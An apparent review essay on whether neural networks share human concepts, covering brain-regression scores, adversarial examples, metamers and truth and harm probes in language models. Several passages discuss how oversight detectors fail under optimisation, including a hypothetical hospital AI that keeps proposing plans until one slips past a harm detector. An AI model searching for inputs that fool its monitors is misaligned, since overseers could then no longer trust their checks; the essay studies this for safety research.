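In a typical experiment, people look at thousands of photographs in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner. The scanner tracks changes in blood oxygen, a sign of neural activity, in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Researchers run the same photographs through a network and record its activations. They then fit a linear map that predicts each voxel's response as a weighted sum of the activations.

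Let *X* be a table of activations with one row per photograph, and *Y* a table of brain responses to the same photographs. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, choose the weights *W* that minimise

‖*Y* − *XW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖².

The first part is the prediction error. The second part penalises large weights, which makes the map less likely to fit chance features of the particular photographs. λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers fit the weights on some of the photographs and test them on the rest. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses.

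Even a perfect model would score below 1, because a voxel responds slightly differently each time a person sees the same photograph. Suppose a voxel's responses on two viewings have a correlation of 0.36 across the photographs. If the differences are random, a perfect model's correlation with a single viewing would be √0.36, or 0.6. Researchers often divide the raw score by this maximum, called the noise ceiling, so a network that scores 0.45 on this voxel reaches 75% of the possible score. Raugel and colleagues report raw correlations, which is one reason their numbers look lower than those in studies that make this correction.

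### What a high score leaves open

A linear map can predict brain responses well even when most of the network is nothing like the brain. Suppose a patch of cortex responds only to fur, and a network has 1,000 features, one of which is fur. The map can put all its weight on that feature and predict the patch perfectly, even though nothing in the patch corresponds to the other 999. A network with more varied features is more likely to contain whatever a given patch responds to, so the score partly reflects variety.

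The opinion piece *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* argues that the field has mostly been rediscovering general properties of linear regression. In its leading example, the networks that best predicted neural activity did not match key properties of the circuit that produced it. The piece treats this as an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. Gröger and colleagues add that the choice of similarity measure can change which networks look most like the brain.

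Cueva (2024) tested the measures using recordings from five experiments on nonhuman primates, adjusting artificial datasets until they resembled the neural activity. Some of these datasets scored highly on linear regression and CKA without encoding the variables that mattered for the animals' tasks. Similarly, Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) report in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* that networks that predict neurons' responses to natural images well vary dramatically in how useful they are for designing images that drive particular neurons.

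*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes a stricter test that treats the network like another animal. Researchers can convert one animal's neural responses into another's, in both directions. If a network resembles a typical animal, they should also be able to convert between its responses and a brain's in both directions. In the example above, the conversion from brain to network would fail, because a patch that responds only to fur cannot predict the 999 other features.

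Mappings in both directions between AI activations and human brain responses matter for alignment. If a simple map predicts the brain responses from the activations, the AI's representation contains distinctions that people make, in a form that is easy to read. Any part of the activations that cannot be predicted from brain responses may have no human counterpart, and Christiano and colleagues worry that a plan could depend on that part. *Do deep neural networks have brain-like representations*, a review of this literature written with AI alignment in mind, suggests that similarity to brains could affect how hard ontology identification is.

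### The dimensions that networks and brains share

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, predicted network activity from brain activity to find out whether the brain-like parts of a network are specific to its design or appear in every network. They compared three sets of trained vision networks: 20 that differed only in their random starting weights, 19 with different architectures, and nine trained on different tasks, such as recognising objects or solving jigsaw puzzles.

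They split each layer's activity into principal components, which are directions at right angles to one another, ranked by how much the activity varies along them. They gave each of the more than 200,000 components two scores. Universality was the median accuracy with which the other networks could predict the component. Brain similarity was the average accuracy with which it could be predicted from the fMRI responses of eight people who had all seen the same 872 photographs.

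Most components scored near zero on both universality and how well brain responses predicted them. Brain responses best predicted the few components that were highly universal, and hardly any components were brain-like but peculiar to a few networks. The correlation between the two scores was between 0.61 and 0.68 in the three sets. Part of this correlation comes from the components' size, since the largest tend to be the most universal. After Chen and Bonner controlled for rank, the correlation fell to between 0.29 and 0.40. Adjusting for the reliability of the brain data did not change the overall pattern.

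Untrained networks also had universal components, because some regularities in photographs survive random processing. But these components were much less brain-like, so most of the resemblance to brains came from training. In a late layer, the untrained networks' components mainly reflected coarse differences in brightness, while those of trained networks grouped photographs of people, animals, food and sports.

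*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Hosseini and colleagues that also found a closer match between human visual cortex and the structure that networks share. Mahner, Lam and colleagues extend the result to macaques. Among 162 vision models, those with more universal representations better predicted recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that is important for recognising objects (correlation 0.74).

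When Chen and Bonner kept only the ten, or even five, most universal components of each network, the network's representational similarity to the visual cortex rose slightly. In a short forum post with the same title as the paper, *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, a reader called the study "among the strongest evidence yet" for the natural abstraction hypothesis.

The study makes it less likely that architecture or training task explains the resemblance. It provides less evidence about the role of the data, because nearly all the networks learned from similar photographs. In a preliminary test, networks trained on separate collections of objects, scenes, faces and places still shared some brain-like components, but people had taken all those photographs too. Chen and Bonner also warn that which features count as universal depends on which networks are compared. Networks trained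 to count red pixels would share that feature, but it would have little in common with a brain's representations.

Ten components may also seem to be enough because the comparison can't detect weaker ones. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that the visual cortex spreads information about a scene over thousands of dimensions, each with less variation than the last. Once researchers align different people's brain responses, they find the same dimensions across people. Methods that concentrate on the strongest dimensions have therefore missed most of the information. A network could match the strongest ten and still lack many distinctions that people's brains share.

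### Larger networks, longer training and other pictures

Raugel and colleagues trained versions of the vision network DINOv3 to separate the effects of size, training and data. DINOv3 learns without labels, so people do not tell it which categories to use. The researchers compared it with fMRI recordings from eight people and magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings from four. MEG measures the magnetic fields of brain activity with precise timing.

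The average correlation across voxels rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after it, and reached 0.45 in the best voxel. The untrained network therefore already had a third of the final average, which supports the complaint that linear maps overstate similarity. Size had a small but consistent effect, with a score of 0.096 for a version with 21 million parameters and 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion.

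Early in training, the network came to match brain areas that handle simple visual properties, but it matched areas in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, only after much more training. The areas it matched last were also those that grow most between infancy and adulthood.

To test the effect of data, Raugel and colleagues trained three copies of a 300-million-parameter version on ten million images each. They used ordinary photographs from sources such as Instagram and street views for one copy, satellite images for another, and microscope images of cells for the third. Training made all three more brain-like, so some of what they learned must be useful for many kinds of image. But the copy trained on ordinary photographs became the most brain-like, with an advantage in most of the brain regions examined, including the earliest visual area.

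This is roughly what Kulveit would predict for learners that share our physics but not our usual view of the world. However, the brain recordings came from people looking at ordinary scenes and objects, so the networks trained on satellite and cell images may have scored lower partly because those pictures differed from their training images. Testing people and networks on satellite images as well would help separate these explanations.

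### Language models and the brain

Researchers have made similar comparisons using brain activity recorded while people read or listened to stories. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies published between 2023 and 2025, 22 of which used linear maps to predict brain activity. They conclude that the studies generally support the platonic hypothesis. Larger and more capable models tended to match brain activity better, as did models trained on images or sound as well as text.

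The effect of model size is less certain than this suggests. Antonello and colleagues found that brain prediction improved with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling produced roughly the same gain. But larger models usually have longer vectors, which give a linear map more features for predicting brain activity. Lin and colleagues controlled for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same architecture and vector length. The advantage of larger models then shrank or reversed.

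More training data may also stop improving the match quite early. A study of GPT-2 covered by the review found that training on 100 million words, comparable to what a child might encounter, produced nearly the maximum match. Models trained on billions of words got better at predicting text without becoming more brain-like. Another study still found a match in language areas after controlling for individual words and for how well the model predicted the next word. The shared structure seems to include more than word prediction, though these results don't identify what else it includes.

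A model's middle layers usually match human representations best. The last layers are more specialised for the training task. Someone looking for human concepts in a language model would therefore do better to start in the middle than at the output.

Training models to follow instructions has had mixed effects. One study of 25 models found that it improved the match by 6% on average, while another found no significant benefit after controlling for size. López-Cardona and colleagues judged qualitatively whether each study supported the hypothesis, and the studies used different recordings and methods, so their review does not show how large any of these effects is.

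### When more accurate networks match brains less

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) argue in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that the best vision networks are no longer the most brain-like, as they should be if capability drives networks towards the representations that brains use. They compared networks' accuracy on ImageNet with their ability to predict the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys. Up to about 70% accuracy, more accurate networks predicted the responses better, eventually explaining about half of the variation. Beyond that point, the predictions got worse as accuracy rose.

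*Brain-Score*, the paper that introduced the benchmark used in this comparison, had already reported that the correlation between accuracy and similarity to the brain was weaker at around 70% accuracy. It also found that some smaller networks were more brain-like than many of the most accurate ones.

Linsley and colleagues found the same reversal in a different set of monkey recordings and a large library of networks. Of the networks, 111 were as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of those four, EVA-02 (2023), matched the neurons no better than MobileNetV3 (2019). Accuracy and the amount of training data helped to explain how well the less accurate networks matched the neurons, but no design choice the researchers examined helped to explain this for the more accurate ones.

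In an online game called ClickMe, participants highlighted the parts of a picture that they thought were important for recognising the object. Linsley and colleagues compared the resulting maps with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The closest-matching network captured about half of the variation in the human maps. More accurate networks matched less well because they relied more on background textures and other cues that people found less important, including watermarks in some cases.

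The researchers partly reversed this by training networks to classify pictures using the same regions of the pictures that people use. These networks also better predicted how the monkeys' neurons responded. Capable networks can therefore learn more human-like features, but the usual training no longer ensures that they do.

Raugel and colleagues' larger networks were more brain-like, which seems to contradict Linsley and colleagues. But Raugel and colleagues varied size within one family of networks and compared them with human fMRI data, while Linsley and colleagues compared many designs with the activity of monkeys' neurons. Many of those designs had received final training on ImageNet, where a watermark can help a network get the right answer. Huh and colleagues expect convergence in systems that are good at many tasks, so a decline in brain-likeness among networks tuned for one task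 is weaker evidence against their view. The decline still suggests that a rising score on a popular benchmark is weak evidence that a network's concepts are becoming more like ours.

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues more broadly against strong universality, the claim that all perceptual systems learn the same structure. It accepts that brains and networks share some representations, but argues that the systematic differences between perceptual systems contradict this claim.

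### Choosing the odd one out

Researchers can avoid the problems of brain recordings by asking people which things seem alike. In an odd-one-out test, a person sees three pictures and chooses the one least like the other two. Given a spaniel, a wolf and a van, nearly everyone would presumably choose the van. If a dog basket replaces the van, the choice depends on whether the person is thinking about animals or pets. Researchers can use many such choices to work out which properties people use to compare things.

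Researchers find the two pictures that a network represents as most similar and take the remaining one as its answer. Guessing would match a person's choice a third of the time.

Mahner and colleagues used this test to find out whether the properties that networks share are also the ones people use. They ran 22,248 photographs through each of their 162 models, with 12 photographs of each of 1,854 kinds of object. For each model they made a table *S* of the similarity between every two photographs, and approximated it as

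*S* ≈ *WW*ᵀ,

where *W* has one row per photograph and 50 columns, with no negative numbers. Each column is a dimension, such as how strongly a photograph expresses "food". Two photographs count as similar if they score highly on the same dimensions.

The researchers then matched each model's dimensions with those of every other model and scored how consistently each dimension reappeared, after correcting for chance. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, so even the most universal dimensions fell well short of the 0.84 that repeated runs on the same model typically reached.

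Models with more universal dimensions better predicted which item people chose as the odd one out, with a correlation of 0.76. Mahner and colleagues also divided each model's dimensions into a more universal half and a more model-specific half. The universal half matched people's choices 42% of the time and the model-specific half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. The difference is reliable, but neither half predicts individual choices well. Some errors are unavoidable because people don't always agree on the odd one out.

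Architecture, model size and accuracy on ImageNet did not explain which models had more universal dimensions. But among networks with the same architecture and data, those trained to classify objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on simpler image-processing tasks such as removing noise. In another comparison, a network trained only on faces scored about half as high as networks trained on varied objects. These differences fit the argument that broad training leaves fewer good solutions, though classifying objects is also the task that depends most directly on human categories.

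Developers can also train a network to judge similarity as people do. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025) reports that such networks are more consistent with human judgements, do better on a range of machine-learning tasks and cope better with unfamiliar data. Mahner and colleagues tested nine models trained in this way, and eight had more universal dimensions than before. These results favour the view that many human concepts are useful ways to organise the visual world. If our concepts were mostly quirks of our species, imposing them on a network should have made it perform worse.

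Behavioural tests have some of the same weaknesses as brain comparisons when researchers adjust a network to fit people's answers. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) generated artificial answers from known models and tried to identify which model had produced them, allowing a linear transformation of each candidate. It identified the right model less than 80% of the time, even with millions of simulated trials. Mahner and colleagues did not fit their dimensions to people's answers in this way, so this objection applies less to their result.

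A network's score on one test is also a weak predictor of its scores on others. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) compared 80 vision models on 69 measures of similarity to brains or human behaviour. The average correlation between measures was 0.198, and some brain and behaviour scores were negatively correlated. "Human-like" therefore covers several properties, and a network can have some without the others.

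### Broad categories and fine distinctions

To find out what the shared dimensions represent, Mahner and colleagues showed people the 64 photographs that scored highest on each of 1,059 selected dimensions. People found no clear pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal ones. They said that about 80% of the most universal ones grouped photographs by a shared object or concept, sometimes along with a similar appearance.

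The photographs' scores confirmed this. In the most universal tenth of dimensions, about 78% of the variation was between different kinds of object, whereas in the least universal tenth, about 71% was between photographs of the same kind of object, which can differ in colour, texture or viewpoint. Networks therefore agree most about what an object is, and the dimensions they agree on are the ones people find easiest to understand.

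But removing a model-specific dimension changed a network's similarity table as much as removing a universal one did. Much of what organises a network's representations is therefore neither widely shared nor easy for people to interpret. The method may exaggerate this, because it can miss features that a network stores in overlapping directions.

This is good evidence that people and networks agree about kinds of object, but it doesn't show whether they agree more about broad categories than about fine ones. The 1,854 kinds are everyday ones, at about the level of "dog" or "chair". Comparing them with separate photographs of the same dog is different from comparing a broad category such as "animal" with a fine one such as "spaniel".

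Most odd-one-out questions are also a weak test of fine distinctions. If the 1,854 kinds fell into about 37 equal groups, such as animals, tools and vehicles, three kinds chosen at random would all come from the same group only about once in 1,500 questions. A network could do well by learning the groups and almost nothing about the differences within them. Chen and Bonner's result has the same limitation, because the universal components formed clusters such as animals and food, and a handful of components was enough to match the brain by the usual measure.

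There is therefore good evidence that networks and people agree about broad categories, but their agreement about finer ones is mostly untested. Vision and language models differ more in fine detail, but that comparison didn't include people. The human studies used everyday objects, which volunteers can judge without training. A closer test for the hospital AI would have doctors pick the odd one out from the records of three intensive care patients, one of them permanently sedated, and compare their choice with the AI's.

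## Whether the agreement survives optimisation and unusual inputs

Nearly all the similarity scores so far come from ordinary inputs, such as photographs, captions and everyday objects. An AI that searches for plans can reach cases far from these, like the permanent sedation plan in the hospital AI example. A simple calculation shows that two concepts can match closely on ordinary cases and still differ badly on the case that maximises one of them.

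Suppose the hospital AI rates patients by how steady their readings are, and a little sedative improves both the readings and the patient's condition. On some scale, the AI's rating equals the dose, *d*. The doctor's rating also equals *d* up to a dose of 3, but beyond that it falls as 6 − *d*. The hospital's records cover 998 patients with doses spread between 0 and 3, and two with a dose of 4. Across these records, the two ratings correlate at above 0.99. But if the AI may choose any dose up to 10, it will choose 10, which it rates at 10 and the doctor rates at −4.

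The best-studied test of this kind uses image classifiers. Researchers can calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter a network's answer, so they can search efficiently for pictures on which the network and people disagree. An adversarial example is a picture altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, use such examples to distinguish agreement in most cases, which ordinary tests measure, from agreement in all cases, which only an active search can test.

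### Predictive features that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many adversarial examples exploit features that predict the right label but that people don't use. On this view, these examples are not random flaws that differ from network to network.

Let *y* be +1 for a picture of a dog and −1 for a cat, and let *f*(*x*) be the value of a feature of picture *x*. The feature is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an attacker changes every picture in the most harmful way allowed.

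Suppose 1,000 pixels are each one brightness step lighter than average in pictures of dogs and one step darker in pictures of cats. Each pixel also varies by about 10 steps from picture to picture, so a single pixel barely helps to tell dogs from cats. But the pixels' differences from average add up to about +1,000 for dogs and −1,000 for cats, with random variation of only about 316 if the pixels vary independently. The sum therefore predicts the label very well, though nobody would see it. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255 can shift the sum by 8,000 and reverse it, but could hardly turn floppy ears into pointed ones with such small changes.

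To test whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered every picture in a training set until an ordinary classifier assigned it to a different class, then gave it that wrong label. A person would see, for example, an obvious dog labelled "frog". The researchers trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
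|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, wrong labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, one fixed wrong label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. The 43.7% in the last row is the most informative result, because a classifier can reach it only by learning the features that the alterations added. If every training picture of a dog has the label "frog", a classifier that relies on what people see will call real dogs frogs and get almost everything wrong. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

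Ilyas and colleagues also trained five different architectures on the altered pictures with fixed wrong labels. The architectures that learned most from these pictures were also most easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the original network. This suggests networks with different designs learn some of the same hidden features.

Networks can therefore converge on concepts that differ from ours. Of Wentworth's three claims, these results support convergence, since several learners find the same features, but count against human-compatibility.

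People may have some sense of the features that networks respond to. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, describes an experiment in which people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images, and reports that they did well above chance for most of the images. But people can guess a machine's answer without classifying the pictures the same way themselves. The paper also raises the question of whether these features are real patterns that people miss or artefacts.

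### How far networks share their weaknesses

Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples have other causes. Crawford and colleagues estimated how many by attacking one network and showing the altered pictures to four others that differed only in their random seed. If the four hardly changed their combined answer, the attack had probably exploited a quirk of the first network.

When the attacker could change each pixel by at most 3 steps out of 255, about 40% of successful attacks fooled the targeted network but not related ones. With a limit of 8 steps, only 0.2% did. Small alterations often exploit flaws specific to one network, while larger ones mostly exploit features that related networks have also learned. A new classifier trained on pictures altered specifically to fool one network and not the others learned almost nothing, reaching at most 11.3% accuracy.

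These networks had the same architecture and training data, and sharing seems weaker between different designs. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found almost no similarity between the parts of a picture that different ordinary classifiers were sensitive to, and a simple attack on one rarely fooled another. The similarity was much higher among classifiers given adversarial training, which means they were trained on adversarial examples with the correct labels. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that attacks carry over best between such classifiers, and suggests that adversarial training moves them towards more meaningful features that different models share. If so, removing features that people can't see can make networks more similar both to us and to each other.

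Two networks also seem able to respond to the same cue in a picture while encoding it in different directions. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), alterations to a picture's pixels fooled other classifiers about as often as they fooled the original one, but alterations to a network's internal activations almost never transferred to other networks. The few exceptions came from the first layer. An auditor would therefore still need a way to translate between networks.

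### Different to us, the same to a network

An adversarial example looks unchanged to people, but a network responds to it differently. Researchers can also search for the reverse, a picture that the network treats as equivalent to a natural one even though people see something else. They call it a model metamer, after the term in colour vision for physically different lights that look the same, such as pure yellow light and a mixture of red and green.

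Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers by adjusting random noise step by step until it produced nearly the same activations at a chosen layer of a network as a natural picture did. Every later layer then also responded similarly to both pictures, so the network gave them the same label. People viewed the metamers and assigned each to one of 16 categories.

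For all ten standard vision networks in the main experiments, including five trained on larger datasets, people recognised metamers from early layers well but did little better than chance on those from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. Networks trained without labels produced similar results, as did two speech-recognition networks, whose metamers sounded like noise. So the problem is not limited to networks trained on human labels or to vision.

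Feather and colleagues then showed each network's metamers to the others. The other networks mostly failed to recognise a standard network's late-layer metamers. Across many networks and layers, other networks recognised the same metamers that people did. Much of the difference between a network and people in this experiment was therefore also a difference between that network and other networks, whereas the hidden features that Ilyas and colleagues describe are shared by groups of networks but not by people.

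The difference matters for oversight. If a hospital used several separately trained AIs to check one another's plans, they might catch an error caused by a blind spot only one of them had, but they would be much less likely to catch an error caused by a predictive shortcut they had all learned.

Combining networks seems to cancel some of their quirks. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) matched each metamer to several networks at once, which made the metamers easier for people to recognise when the networks were convolutional. Groups of ordinary transformers did not produce recognisable metamers, and groups of adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking ones that people often could not identify. Architecture therefore still affects which differences a network ignores.

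The metamer results also show that a network can predict a brain's response to natural photographs, as in the previous section's comparisons, and still treat noise as a photograph of a dog. Three of the first five networks that Feather and colleagues tested ranked first, second and fourth on a leading benchmark of brain similarity at the time. Across 26 vision networks, a better brain score did not reliably go with more recognisable metamers.

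People might have private metamers too, but nobody can generate them without access to the details of a person's brain. Feather and colleagues doubt that every recognition system must have as many as these networks do, because several changes to the networks' training and design made their metamers more recognisable to people.

A related method starts with a real picture and pushes it far from the original while keeping the network's answer the same. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, did this to CIFAR-10 pictures until they dissolved into coloured noise. The network kept the right label every time, while a second network fell to 48.5%. How often another network kept the label depended on the difficulty of the task:

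| Pictures | Share that another network still labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | about 97% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | about 36% |
| Larger photographs (from ImageNet) | about 10% |

Only five people took part in the accompanying pilot, so the comparison with people is weak evidence. The comparison between networks is consistent with the metamer results, because what a network ignores in complex pictures seems to be largely specific to that network.

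### A classifier that looks at several resolutions

Changing a network's design might bring its concepts closer to ours. Fort and Lakshminarayanan designed a classifier inspired by the human eye, which constantly makes small movements and sees an object at varying sharpness. The classifier receives a 32-by-32-pixel picture together with copies reduced to 16, 8 and 4 pixels across and enlarged again. Each copy also has its own noise, small shift in position, and change in contrast and colour. The network classifies the whole stack at once.

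They also noticed that an attack that changes the final layer's prediction from dog to car often leaves the predictions from earlier layers unchanged. Their classifier therefore combines predictions from several layers using a rule called CrossMax. The rule first rescales the predictions so that no layer or class can dominate. It then takes the median or *k*-th highest score for each class instead of the average, so an attacker who fully controls one layer's prediction gains little.

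They reported that the classifier, without any adversarial training, got about 72% of attacked pictures right on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. The attacks also changed the pictures in ways people could understand. In *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, Kulveit describes a cloud that became a mountain when the attack gave it a dark outline and turned its white parts into snow. Kulveit uses this study to support the point that human-like visual concepts can depend on a network's architecture.

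A later evaluation found the classifier much easier to fool. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained it with the published code and first got results close to those in the code's documentation, 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. They then showed that the standard attack had failed partly because the random changes and CrossMax made the attacker's calculations misleading, a problem called gradient masking.

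To get around this, they built their attacks against a version that simply averaged the layers' predictions, then tested the resulting pictures on the real classifier. They also averaged each calculation over many random versions of the picture. Accuracy fell to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. These figures come from the corrected attack, after an earlier version of the evaluation had a bug that allowed alterations ten times too large.

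Zhang and colleagues still consider the multi-resolution idea useful for interpreting networks and generating pictures. Some of their successful attacks changed pictures in understandable ways, but others did not seem to, so readable changes are a poor guarantee that a network will resist unreadable ones. This weakens Kulveit's example of a design change that produces human-like concepts, but strengthens the broader warning that agreement on natural pictures can fail under strong optimisation, since even the apparent fix failed once the search for attacks improved.

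### Larger networks, more data and adversarial training

Larger models and more training data narrow the gap with people on unusual pictures, though more data alone does so slowly. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The tests used pictures with coloured patterns over them, pasted-in objects or added noise, as well as artistic versions, and measured how often a model that had been right became wrong. Ten times more training data was associated with a failure rate about 3 percentage points lower, and a tenfold increase in model size with a rate about 13 points lower. These effects overlap because the larger models tended to have more training data.

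The quality of the data also seemed to matter. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%, although other models were trained on over 100 times as many images. Six people classified pictures under one of the most damaging patterns and were right more than 93% of the time at every strength, while most of the models in that comparison got much worse. Training on such patterns helped one older network cope with new shapes, but not with new colours.

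Zimmerli and colleagues did not tailor their alterations to each model, so their study is better evidence about unusual inputs than about optimisation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimated how far adversarial training could improve accuracy against tailored attacks on CIFAR-10. Accuracy should level off near 90%, roughly human performance, because about a tenth of the attacked pictures no longer fit their original labels. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Better methods could reduce the computation needed, but the estimate covers only matching people on tiny pictures in ten classes, against one kind of alteration.

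Making a network more resistant to that kind of alteration also doesn't guarantee that it handles others better. In the study by Feather and colleagues, adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise, but late-layer metamers were still harder to recognise than natural pictures. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that resisted attacks best did not have significantly more recognisable metamers. Borji found that adversarial training did nothing to stop a network from keeping its label as a picture turned into noise.

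### Concept detectors in language models

Researchers often test whether a language model represents a concept by training a probe, usually a simple classifier that uses the model's activations to predict, for example, whether a statement is true. If optimists are right that developers can find human concepts inside an AI, probes are an obvious way to do it. But they are useful only if they keep working on inputs unlike their training data.

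Truth detectors often become less accurate on unusual inputs. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested ten models from four families. They measured how often a detector scored a random true statement higher than a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Llama 3.1 8B, detectors scored at least 0.96 on simple statements. The scores fell when the researchers added typos, changed the word order to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, or translated the statements into French or Spanish. Negating the statements did not lower the scores.

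A detector could fail on garbled text because it had never seen any. Haller and colleagues ruled this out by training a new detector on each kind of altered text. They conclude that the model's representation of truth had deteriorated, though some garbled statements may have been harder for the model to understand. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, had the steepest decline in the main comparison of detectors, although larger Llama models were slightly more reliable when asked directly whether statements were true.

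A direction can also change what it stands for during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for a "factuality" direction in Gemma 3 27B using yes-or-no questions. Let φ(*q*, *a*) be the detector's score for answer *a* to question *q*. They added up the difference between the correct and incorrect answers over all the questions:

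margin = Σ [φ(*q*, correct) − φ(*q*, incorrect)].

A positive margin means that the detector tends to favour correct answers. When the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the conversation included a few false answers, the margin became negative, meaning that the detector tended to favour incorrect answers. An "ethics" direction reversed in the same way.

The detector might have tracked which answer the model was supposed to give, so Lampinen and colleagues trained a new one that also worked on opposite day. They then gave the model a conversation in which an AI made increasingly grand claims about chakras and its own divinity. The new detector still worked on basic science questions, but its results reversed on questions about the conversation's topic. The effect was weaker in a smaller version of Gemma 3 and slight in the smallest. It was also much weaker after a plainly fictional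 story, which suggests that the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing.

This resembles the two reporters in the vault. One direction might track what is true, and another what the current character would treat as true. The two directions agree in ordinary conversations, so training a detector on those conversations doesn't distinguish them. Lampinen and colleagues tried to separate them using opposite day, but a different kind of role-play still reversed the result. They tested only a few conversations, so it is unclear how often such reversals happen in normal use.

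Other detectors also lose accuracy on unfamiliar text. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tested detectors that rate how well someone writes in a language. Their average agreement with the correct ratings fell from 0.587 on familiar collections of text to 0.379 on unfamiliar ones, barely above a simple baseline. The detectors seem to have relied partly on the texts' language and topics. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that detectors perform poorly on long inputs and conversations of several turns, both common in real use.

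Some detectors hold up much better. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) found that detectors trained on one grammatical rule largely worked on others, especially in larger models, though they were more accurate on the rule they had learned. In *H-Probes* (2026), detectors of hierarchy trained on trees one or two levels deep also worked on trees three or four levels deep and on more natural problems. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested detectors for errors in which a model mixes up which items in a text go together. In all six models, the detectors identified these errors better than the model's own confidence did, without retraining, when the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of distracting material changed.

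The more reliable detectors mostly concern structure that a model can work out from the text itself. Truth also depends on the world, and what a speaker treats as true depends on the speaker. This may explain why detectors of truth are less reliable, although the studies changed their inputs in such different ways that comparing them directly is risky. If the explanation is right, it would be a problem for alignment, which needs detectors of truth and harm more than detectors of grammar.

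In these studies of truth, grammar and hierarchy, the researchers chose unfamiliar inputs but did not search for ones that would fool the detector. If a hospital used a detector to reject harmful plans and let its AI keep proposing plans until one passed, the AI would be searching for such inputs.

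## Whether agreement extends to values and to knowledge beyond ours

A detector built to find harmful plans in one AI will work on another only if both systems represent harm in similar ways. Most comparisons between networks have involved objects, colours and word meanings, but a mismatch would do more damage in an AI's concepts of good and harm, or in any knowledge it has that people don't have.

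### Harm and truth in different language models

Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, moved detectors for concepts such as harm between six language models from four families. For each pair, they ran 600 ordinary sentences through both models and calculated the rotation that best lined up the two sets of activations. They rotated a detector trained on one model and used it on the other, without labelled examples from the second. The simplest detector transferred best. For harm, it is the average activation on harmful inputs minus the average on harmless ones.

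In the scores below, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| What the detector looks for | Trained on the same model | Moved from another model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests among safe ones that sound similar | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Hard maths problems | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| True answers to questions that invite false ones | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Whether the model will give in to the user's opinion | 0.78 | 0.71 |

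Wording alone does not explain the results for harm. On another set of harmful requests, two classifiers that used only the text scored 0.76, while the transferred detectors scored 0.95. Maps more flexible than a rotation matched the 600 sentences more closely but transferred the detectors less well, because they distorted the directions the detectors depend on.

In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, Kim and Han (2026) compared directions for ten properties, including refusal, toxicity and factuality. They described each direction by its similarity to a model's activations on 300 fixed prompts, which gives every model the same coordinates. The average cosine similarity was 0.79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, but only 0.19 between these four and Gemma. Adding a refusal direction built from other models to a new model's activations raised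 its refusal rate by up to 46 percentage points.

The 0.79 figure is probably too high as a measure of shared values, because Kim and Han chose the layer in each model that gave the most agreement between families. Their toxicity direction also came from comparing toxic comments with news articles, so it may partly separate comments from news. Gemma's low score may also be partly due to the method, since two of the six models in Alpman and Altun's study were newer versions of Gemma.

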